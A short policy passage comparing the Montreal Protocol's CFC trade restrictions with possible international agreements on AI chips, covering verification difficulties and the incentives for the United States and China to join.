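Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, and later to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that stayed out could keep using CFCs but would lose suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions gave countries a reason to join, because once enough had done so, each of the others did better by joining too. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money to help them switch. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the agreement.

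Governments could restrict trade in AI chips, cloud computing and AI services in the same way, but the cases differ in important ways. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a country that gives up the most capable AI has no equivalent substitute. CFC emissions can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and others later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace, although inspectors could count chips and visit data centres. Trade restrictions also give a country a reason to join an agreement only if joining lifts them. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking an agreement. To follow the Montreal Protocol's example, the United States would have to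 offer China more chips in return for slowing down under inspection, and those chips would help China catch up if it cheated.
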